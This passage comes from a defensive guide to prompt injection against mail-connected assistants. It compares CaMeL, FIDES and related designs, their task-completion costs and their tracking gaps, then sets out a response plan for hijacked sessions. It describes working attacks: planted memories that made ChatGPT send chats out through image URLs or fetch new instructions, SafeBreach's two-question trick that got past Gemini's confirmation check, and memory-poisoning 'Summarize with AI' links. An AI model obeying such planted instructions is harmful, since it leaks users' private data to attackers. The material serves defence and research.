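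In other cases the rule is too strict, because it depends on what the session can do and not on whether hostile text influences a particular action. Suppose the worker asks the assistant, in one message, to summarise her mail and add a dentist's appointment on Friday at three. The session has all three properties, so someone has to supervise it, even though every detail of the appointment came from her. Meta lets a session change its permissions partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then turning off communication before it opens internal data. That doesn't help with a mailbox, where private data and strangers' text arrive together. Software that tracks where each value came from could add the appointment without asking her.

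### Six ways to restrict a fooled model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the assistant can't summarise them either |
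| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Change what the reading model returns |
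| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text that later steps don't need, such as the user's prompt | Influence the steps before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply three of these patterns to a mail and calendar assistant: plan then execute, code then execute, and dual LLM. They expect little loss of usefulness, because the emails should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But they think general-purpose assistants built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. A provider of a product like ChatGPT may therefore have to apply a pattern to particular kinds of request, such as mail summaries, and use weaker protection for the rest.

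### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed the dual LLM design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023). The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. It stores its results under names such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can have the software display "summary 1" without reading the summary itself.

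This design stops an email from adding a tool call, but the email can still change the data that a call uses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind and others, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. If an attacker can edit the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then makes the call as planned, but the document goes to the attacker.

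The team's own design, CaMeL, adds checks on the data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before any part of the system has read outside data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and makes the tool calls. When a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and can require an answer in a particular form, such as an email address.

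The interpreter also attaches a label, which CaMeL calls a capability, to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it, which differs from a capability in Hardy's sense. If the program extracts an address from an email, the address inherits the email's label. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy might always allow reading mail but allow sending only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

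### The office worker's mail with a planted email

Suppose the office worker types "summarise today's mail" into an assistant built this way, and one of the twenty emails contains an instruction to find her old salary negotiation and send it to an outside address. The privileged model has already written its program, which fetches today's messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the summary. Even if the email fools the quarantined model, that model can't search the mailbox or send anything, and the program has no step that does either. Separating planning from reading stops the theft before any policy has to refuse an action.

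The policy is needed if she instead types "send Maria the budget document she asked for this morning" and a planted email gives a false new address for Maria.

| Step | What the assistant does | Effect of the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes a program to fetch the mail, find the document's name and Maria's address, and send the document | None, since the planning model hasn't read it |
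| Fetch | Retrieves the mail and labels it untrusted | The false address enters the data |
| Extract | Has the quarantined model return the name and address | The model returns the attacker's address |
| Check | Examines the recipient's label before sending | The address comes from untrusted mail and isn't a known contact, so **the policy stops the email or asks her** |

The planted email could instead name a different document, so that Maria receives the salary negotiation. A policy that checks only recipients would allow this. The label on the salary document can stop it if the label lists who may read the document and Maria isn't included.

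The provider also has to treat displaying the summary as an action. The quarantined model has read today's messages, so it could leak them through an image's address, as in EchoLeak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that links can leak data in this way. The software could remove images and links from the summary, or display it as plain text.

### How Microsoft's FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time. The planning model can see the result of one tool call before choosing the next, as long as the result is trusted. If it isn't, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this for individual fields, so in a list of emails the model might see a trusted date but not the subject or body.

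FIDES labels data for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. For example, if the worker and her manager may read one email, and the worker and a colleague may read another, only the worker may read text based on both.

Two policies use these labels. One allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The other allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. An administrator can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For example, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient might have to be trusted, while the message text may come from a web page. *SPA* (2026) contrasts FIDES, which maintains a label for everything its planner has seen, with CaMeL, which attaches richer information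 about sources and permitted readers to individual values.

FIDES can also handle some requests that are awkward to plan in advance, as CaMeL does. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if one of today's emails requests one. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns only yes or no to the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading them. A planted email can still create a false meeting, but a yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction to search for her salary.

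### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted instructions, gives some idea of how much these designs limit an assistant's ability to complete tasks. CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. However, when Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), switching on its policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed.

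Costa and colleagues give fuller results for FIDES with GPT-4o. They also tested an ordinary assistant with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
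| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A simple average over the four environments falls from about 84% for the unprotected assistant to 50% for FIDES. The loss is smaller in the workspace environment, which is closest to the office worker's situation. Only 5% of the tasks there required the planner to act on what it read, compared with about 43% in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

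Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Today's models may do better, but the policy would still block the tasks it is designed to forbid.

Against a fixed type of attack in which the attacker knew the available tools, 152 injections succeeded on the ordinary assistant, 21 on FIDES with its checks off, and none on FIDES with its checks on. AgentDojo counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined and rejected them. This result is more convincing than a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks against a filter, because an adaptive attacker who fools the model still faces the same checks.

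The labels in this test were unusually favourable, though, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real provider doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let hostile text straight into the planner.

Counting completed tasks also captures only part of the burden a defence puts on users. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that earlier work relied on this count as its main measure. An assistant that completes every task by asking the worker to approve each step could score well on some tests and still be tiresome to use.

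### Gaps in the tracking

Labels protect data only while the software keeps track of them. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. If the program changes a value only when the worker's salary is below some figure, an unchanged value reveals that her salary is at or above that figure.

They found another gap outside CaMeL's interpreter, in the software that retries a program after it fails. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. A planted email can't lead to a program that exploits this, because CaMeL's planning model doesn't read the email, but a hostile prompt that the user pastes in might.

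FIDES deliberately leaves some of these flows open. It doesn't track what an observer could learn from the assistant's choice of tool calls, and its security model excludes signals such as timing. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking every indirect flow would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the assistant has read something secret. Their compromise is reasonable for large documents but weaker for a short password.

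Part of the difficulty with CaMeL comes from its use of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features inherited from the language make programs hard to analyse in advance. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language for assistants and used a proof checker to verify that its interpreter enforces the labels. With enforcement always on, their assistant completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof covers only how labels are handled, so someone still has to assign the right labels and write policies that forbid unsafe flows.

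The labels also have to carry over between conversations and between assistants. In ZombieAgent, instructions from a hostile file stayed in ChatGPT's memory, and a later session would need a record that they came from the file. *SPA* extends tracking to assistants that persist across requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two related systems. GAAP keeps a history of what it has disclosed across tasks, which could help against an attacker who collects a secret in small pieces. Multi-CaMeL, which is for several assistants working together, sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels.

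### Requests that depend on what the assistant reads

If the office worker types "do whatever my manager asks for in today's mail", no model can write the complete program before reading the mail, because the manager may want a document, a meeting or an answer to a question. A provider could let the quarantined model choose from a short list of common tasks, such as "schedule a meeting" or "draft a reply", and have the planning model plan the remaining steps. The worker would have to handle any other requests herself.

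*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixed plans are brittle because something as simple as a missing piece of software can stop them. The assistant then needs a new plan and often a new policy. The criticism is fair, but replanning reopens the original problem if hostile text can cause an error and then influence the new plan. The planning model should therefore receive a restricted description of the error, such as "file not found", without the text that a website or document returned.

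An assistant that operates a computer through screenshots is an especially hard case because it normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planning model write branches for situations it might encounter, such as a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

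Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit a legitimate branch in the planner's program. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can make the reading model report a cookie notice, and the program then clicks on the advertisement. They call this branch steering. A policy can't easily prevent it because a click, unlike "send email", has no fixed meaning. Checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking a second model, can catch some attempts, but Foerster and colleagues devised attacks against both checks.

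Later work has recovered some of the lost usefulness. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that its system, COBRA, completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the corresponding system by Foerster and colleagues. COBRA's completion tests allowed up to five attempts per task. A user who asks an assistant to send an email can't safely let it try five times, so these rates may overstate COBRA's usefulness for such tasks.

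### False content in a permitted answer

All of these designs let the worker's assistant summarise hostile mail, so a planted email can still put false information into the summary, such as an invented deadline, or make the quarantined model return nothing. Costa and colleagues didn't count an attack as successful if it only changed text, without altering the assistant's actions or leaking confidential data. Their result of no successful attacks therefore doesn't show that the worker's summary is true.

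False content can also contain stolen data. Suppose she asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email using information from her recent messages. The program has to search her mail and send a reply, and the supplier is a permitted recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if the supplier's email contains an injection, the quarantined model might hide sensitive information in the reply using characters that don't appear on screen. Restricting who may read each message can prevent this, but she then has to approve every legitimate reply that uses a message the supplier isn't allowed to read.

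A provider can limit the damage to a summary by using the map-reduce pattern. A separate call to the quarantined model would summarise each email, and ordinary software would list the twenty results in order under their real senders and subjects. The planted email could make its own entry false, but it couldn't remove a colleague's deadline from another entry. The worker would get a longer and less readable summary, since no model would combine related messages.

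### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain its security policies, and that users may tire of answering its questions. This could be a lot of work, since the provider would need to decide, for each of the hundreds of apps in ChatGPT's directory, which data to trust, who may read it and which actions are dangerous. Some labels can come from existing records. For example, Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

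Strict labels also tend to spread, a problem called label creep. If the assistant reads the worker's salary negotiation and the software then marks everything the assistant writes as confidential, the assistant may be unable to tell her team when lunch is. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in systems of several cooperating assistants. Keeping sensitive tools with particular assistants reduced the spread. Using more assistants also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of assistants. None of the arrangements eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a controlled way to remove labels. The simulation counted affected tool calls and contained no language model, so it shows how labels spread but not how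 many real tasks would fail.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced a result. On AgentDojo, it reduced label creep while a FIDES-like policy let through none of 34 attack calls. By the rule of three (3/34), that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. Estimating influence also brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed labels were supposed to avoid, since a wrong estimate could remove a needed label.

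*APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and, when a policy blocks an action, searches for a permitted way to continue. This is the safer approach for the worker's mailbox. If the search fails, her task goes undone, but that harms her less than leaking a secret, which could happen if a label were wrongly removed.

Checking the program before it runs can also prevent unnecessary failures. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, object that CaMeL checks each call only just before it happens, so a task may fail at its last step after a lot of work. CaMeLoT examines the whole program first and shows the planning model how the program could break a rule, so that the model can repair it. It can also enforce rules about a complete task, for example that the assistant must close every support ticket it opens. Its simplified treatment of loops may block some safe programs, and an administrator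 still has to decide the rules.

### A container that writes to a service no policy lists

CaMeL's policies apply to the tool calls in its program. If a tool runs code in a container, a policy can check the code and data that go in, but the interpreter doesn't track what the code does inside the container. A program in one of the containers that Check Point examined could have written the worker's mail into the shared package service without making another tool call. There would probably have been no policy for that service, because the containers were only supposed to fetch packages from it.

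The planted instruction in that attack came from a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT, so it could also have reached the planning model directly. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt and the system's instructions. The planning model might therefore have written a program that carried out the theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise warn that most of their patterns don't protect users who copy prompts from an attacker's website.

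CaMeL would still have made the attack less flexible. Because the planning model writes the program before the container reads anything, a task fetched from the package service couldn't have added new tool calls. The attacker would have had to specify the whole theft in the planted instruction.

The provider can prevent the theft itself by assuming that outsiders can read anything in the container until it has tested the container's connections. The policy would then block programs there from receiving the worker's private mail or files. She could analyse a public spreadsheet but not her company's sales figures. To let her analyse the sales figures safely, the provider would first have to isolate each session's container and the services it uses.

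## Responding when a session may have been hijacked

A hijacking can continue after the user closes the conversation. If the attacker's text made ChatGPT save a memory or create a scheduled task, ChatGPT may act on that memory or task days later in a chat that contains no hostile text, so the response has to cover the whole account and the connected apps.

### Where an instruction can survive

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, depending on plan and region, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and content from connected apps. A saved memory is separate from the chat that produced it, so deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory.

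A scheduled task can run without the user typing anything, and a task that only reads may never pause for approval. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, tasks that respond to events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across an account.

| Where the instruction is | When ChatGPT may use it again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | In any later chat where it seems relevant | Deleting the memory and the chat it came from |
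| Old chat | When ChatGPT draws on past chats | Deleting the chat |
| Scheduled task | At a set time, or after an event such as a new email | Deleting the task |
| Custom GPT | Whenever the user opens it | No longer using that GPT |
| Email, event or shared document | When ChatGPT searches the app | Deleting the item in the app |
| File in Library | When ChatGPT draws on the file | Deleting the file from Library |

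Content deleted from one of these places can also return from another. If the office worker deletes a false memory but keeps the file it came from, ChatGPT may save the memory again the next time it reads the file.

### Rehberger's remote control of ChatGPT

Rehberger's 2024 work on ChatGPT's memory is still the clearest account of what an attacker could do with one planted memory. But OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT uses memory and opens links.

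*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes his first attack, on the macOS app. A website made ChatGPT save an instruction to memory. In every later chat, ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to his server in image URLs. OpenAI blocked this route in September 2024, but websites could still plant memories. It had closed his earlier report about false memories, classifying it as a model safety issue.

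The planted instruction in that attack stayed the same, but Rehberger then found a way to send new ones. He presented the method at the Black Hat Europe conference and published it in January 2025 as *AI Domination* on Embrace The Red. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Text on the page planted a memory telling ChatGPT to fetch further instructions from other GitHub pages that Rehberger wrote. He had planned for ChatGPT to check for new instructions once a day, but for the demonstration it checked at the start of each new conversation.

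One instruction changed the user's name in memory. Another made ChatGPT generate an image based on the false memories Rehberger had planted. GitHub passed OpenAI's check on web addresses, but he couldn't read GitHub's logs, so he used Azure storage, which was also permitted, to collect stolen data. Zenity later used Azure storage in AgentFlayer.

Rehberger controlled his own test sessions and didn't try to build a network of real victims. He reported the problems to OpenAI in early October 2024. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory and stop using tools automatically once a chat contains untrusted text. A year later, ZombieAgent showed that planted memories could still make ChatGPT fetch an attacker's instructions.

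### SafeBreach's false memory and daily task in Gemini

Asking the user first helps only if she understands the question. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the victim asks Gemini's voice assistant on an Android phone to read her notifications. One comes from an attacker, who can send it through any app that shows messages on the phone, such as WhatsApp or Slack.

A hostile message could once make Gemini wait for an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", and then act. Google blocked this after SafeBreach's earlier work with calendar invitations. SafeBreach inferred from its tests that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last question, so it made Gemini ask two questions at once. In the first, Gemini asked permission for the attacker's action, but in a language the user didn't speak or in on-screen text that it didn't read aloud. The second was harmless, and when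 the user answered it with "yes", Gemini treated the reply as permission for the attacker's action.

SafeBreach used this method to make Gemini remember a false name for the user and create a task that would read her recent messages every day at 8 pm. Gemini's memory belongs to the whole Google account, so a message to her phone could affect her conversations on a computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach doesn't report sending the messages to an attacker or give a success rate for the method.

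SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks.

*Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) describes GhostWriter, a demonstration in which planted memories influenced AI agents' later answers and actions.

### Attempts on real users

The best evidence of memory planting outside laboratories comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts intended to change an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses was a security vendor.

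The companies put these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens an assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools for website owners. If the office worker clicks such a button on a payroll company's blog, her assistant may recommend that company months later without her knowing why.

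Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many memories changed. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot.

In April 2026 Google described a search for hostile instructions on public websites. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for common injection phrases, then used Gemini to classify the matches and had people check the results. Most were pranks or attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data, but Google saw little sophistication in them. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

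That search couldn't cover private mail, shared documents or most social media, which are important ways into a hosted assistant. It could also miss wording that didn't match a known pattern. The low number of serious attacks it found on public pages is therefore only weak evidence about how many reach the office worker's inbox.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes injections as "being actively weaponized" and reports websites that tried to make AI agents leak information, delete data or make payments. One scam advertisement contained hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it, but the company knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against an ad checker in use. It rated the severity of attacks by what the attackers intended, because it had little information on whether they succeeded.

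None of these investigations confirmed that a criminal had used a planted memory to steal data from a real user's chat assistant, and none found a hostile scheduled task in use. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that attackers aren't yet using planted memories widely and that most examples come from researchers. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told IT Pro that this gives organisations time to prepare.

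### The response in order

An unfamiliar scheduled task, or a memory or search the user can't explain, is reason enough to respond without waiting for proof. She can save copies, disconnect apps and pause tasks in a few minutes, then reconnect or resume them later. She should also stop typing in the suspicious conversation, since each message could start another hidden task.

| Step | User | Administrator | Provider |
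|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the conversation and logs | Copy the chat, its labels, the memories and the tasks | Export the workspace's records and the connected apps' logs | Keep the session's full records, including container traffic |
| 2. Disconnect apps and revoke access | Disconnect them in ChatGPT, then remove ChatGPT's access in each app's own settings | Revoke access for the account, or for everyone if others may be affected | Cancel the tokens it holds for the account |
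| 3. Stop scheduled tasks | Pause every task she can't explain | Look for similar tasks in other accounts | Stop matching tasks across its service |
| 4. Inspect and clear memory | Delete false entries and turn Memory off for now | Restrict memory for the workspace if several people are affected | Find memories that came from the same attack |
| 5. Check mail and files | Look for messages, shares and edits she didn't make | Compare the apps' logs with the assistant's | Report what left the session and where it went |
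| 6. Change exposed secrets | Replace her own passwords and keys | Replace the company's keys and warn anyone affected | Replace any of its own credentials that the session could reach |
| 7. Report the incident | Tell her administrator and OpenAI | Send OpenAI the evidence and the times | Fix the flaw and notify other victims |

The user should save the evidence first, because clearing memory or deleting a task can destroy it. She should take screenshots, copy the text, and note the time, the name of any custom GPT and any sources listed below the answer. For each task, she should save the instructions, the latest result and the run history, which OpenAI shows on the Scheduled page. An export of a personal account's data won't include the tasks.

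The administrator may have to act quickly, because some files in Enterprise workspaces can expire after 48 hours if users haven't saved them to Library, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Compliance API, which lets Enterprise customers retrieve workspace records, includes scheduled tasks but not the links users create to share them. It also stops providing a Library file after someone deletes the file.

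If a user sees ChatGPT sending emails, she should disconnect the mailbox before copying the conversation, which will still be there afterwards.

Disconnecting an app in ChatGPT cuts off ChatGPT's access to it in every chat and scheduled task at once. The user should then remove ChatGPT's access in the app's own settings, because a second ChatGPT account may have its own connection. Changing a Google password is less urgent, because ChatGPT connects to Google apps without it.

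The next step is to check scheduled tasks, which may still be able to search the web or use an app the user overlooked. It is better to pause a suspicious task than delete it, at least until someone has recorded it. Most plans allow between 3 and 15 active tasks, so she can read them all. An unfamiliar task isn't always hostile, since connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create one called "Weekly finances update". If she has shared a hostile task, she should also warn the recipients, because deleting the link doesn't delete their copies.

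Clearing memory takes more care because the memory summary can leave things out, and a clean one doesn't prove that nothing remains. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete its source. The user should copy the summary and any saved memories, delete the false entries, and check her custom instructions and Library for text she didn't put there.

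She should then leave Memory off for as long as she keeps the suspicious chat as evidence. OpenAI says that if she turns Memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in her history. In the meantime, she can use an unpersonalised temporary chat, which doesn't use or create memories.

Checking mail and files can reveal damage that disconnecting ChatGPT doesn't undo. If the assistant shared a Drive file with an outsider, that person can keep opening it until someone removes the permission. If it sent a colleague false bank details, a quick phone call may prevent a payment.

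The user should cut off ChatGPT's access before replacing passwords and keys, because it might otherwise read the new ones in her mailbox. If a key that controls payments is too urgent to wait, she should replace it at once from an account ChatGPT can't reach. The mail provider's log may show which messages ChatGPT opened. If it doesn't, she should assume that the attacker has every password and key the session could have read. She can't replace a salary figure or a diagnosis, so she can only tell the people affected.

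The user should report the attack even if she doesn't yet understand all of it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, so a late report could arrive after useful evidence is gone. The report should include the hostile text, the times and the name of the GPT or website involved, but not the private emails the assistant found.

### Looking for other victims

An attack that reached one employee may have reached others. Organisations that use Microsoft's security products can run searches, provided by Microsoft, for links in emails and Teams messages that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". The searches can also show who clicked the links. They cover a week by default and can cover up to 30 days. They won't find an instruction inside an ordinary email or document, so an administrator should also search mailboxes and shared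 drives for text from the known attack.

The provider can search more widely than a user can. It should look for memories that attackers have already planted, because fixing the flaw doesn't delete them, and tell users which ones it removes. A fix may also be incomplete. After OpenAI closed the image route in 2024, websites could still plant memories.

This would be easier if every memory carried a record of where it came from and when, as Kasabji recommends. The provider could then find every memory that came from a hostile page. Kasabji also suggests that memories from unverified sources should expire. This would limit how long an unnoticed instruction could last, though users would have to repeat some genuine preferences.

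### The office worker's morning

Suppose an email in the office worker's summary gets past OpenAI's safeguards and makes ChatGPT search for her salary negotiation, save a false memory and create a daily task.

| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | She types "summarise today's mail" and gets an accurate summary | The hidden task runs in the same turn |
| 9:20 | She opens the Scheduled page, sees a task she didn't create and stops using the chat | Another message could start another hidden task |
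| 9:22 | She copies the chat, the task and her memories, then calls her administrator | Later steps may remove this evidence |
| 9:35 | She disconnects all her apps and removes ChatGPT's access in her Google account | ChatGPT can no longer read or send her mail |
| 9:40 | She pauses the task | It might still use the web |
| 9:45 | She deletes the false memory and turns Memory off | New chats won't use the instruction |
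| 10:00 | She finds nothing unusual in her sent mail but removes an outsider's access to a Drive file | Disconnecting ChatGPT didn't end that access |
| 10:30 | The mail log shows that ChatGPT opened a message containing her payroll password, so she changes it | ChatGPT can't read the new one |
| 11:00 | Her administrator reports the attack to OpenAI and searches other mailboxes for the email | Colleagues may have received it too |

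Now suppose she is alarmed at 9:20 and deletes the chat first. It disappears from her account immediately, and neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI says deletion also removes any synchronised app data kept in the conversation, which could have shown what ChatGPT had read. Her administrator would still have the email and Gmail's log, but might never learn what code ChatGPT ran.

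Deleting the chat doesn't end the attack either. It pauses the task but leaves it on the Scheduled page. The false memory and the Gmail connection also remain, so ChatGPT may use the planted instruction again when she starts a new chat. To hide the old chat, she can archive it, which keeps the evidence and may also pause the task. If she has already deleted it, she should write down what she remembers and continue with the other steps.

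Once her employer and OpenAI have the evidence they need, she can delete the suspicious chat, the task and the hostile email. She can then turn Memory back on and reconnect only the apps she needs. She should check her memories and scheduled tasks again after a week. If the false memory has returned, ChatGPT is probably still reading a source that contains the instruction, and she should turn Memory off until she finds that source.
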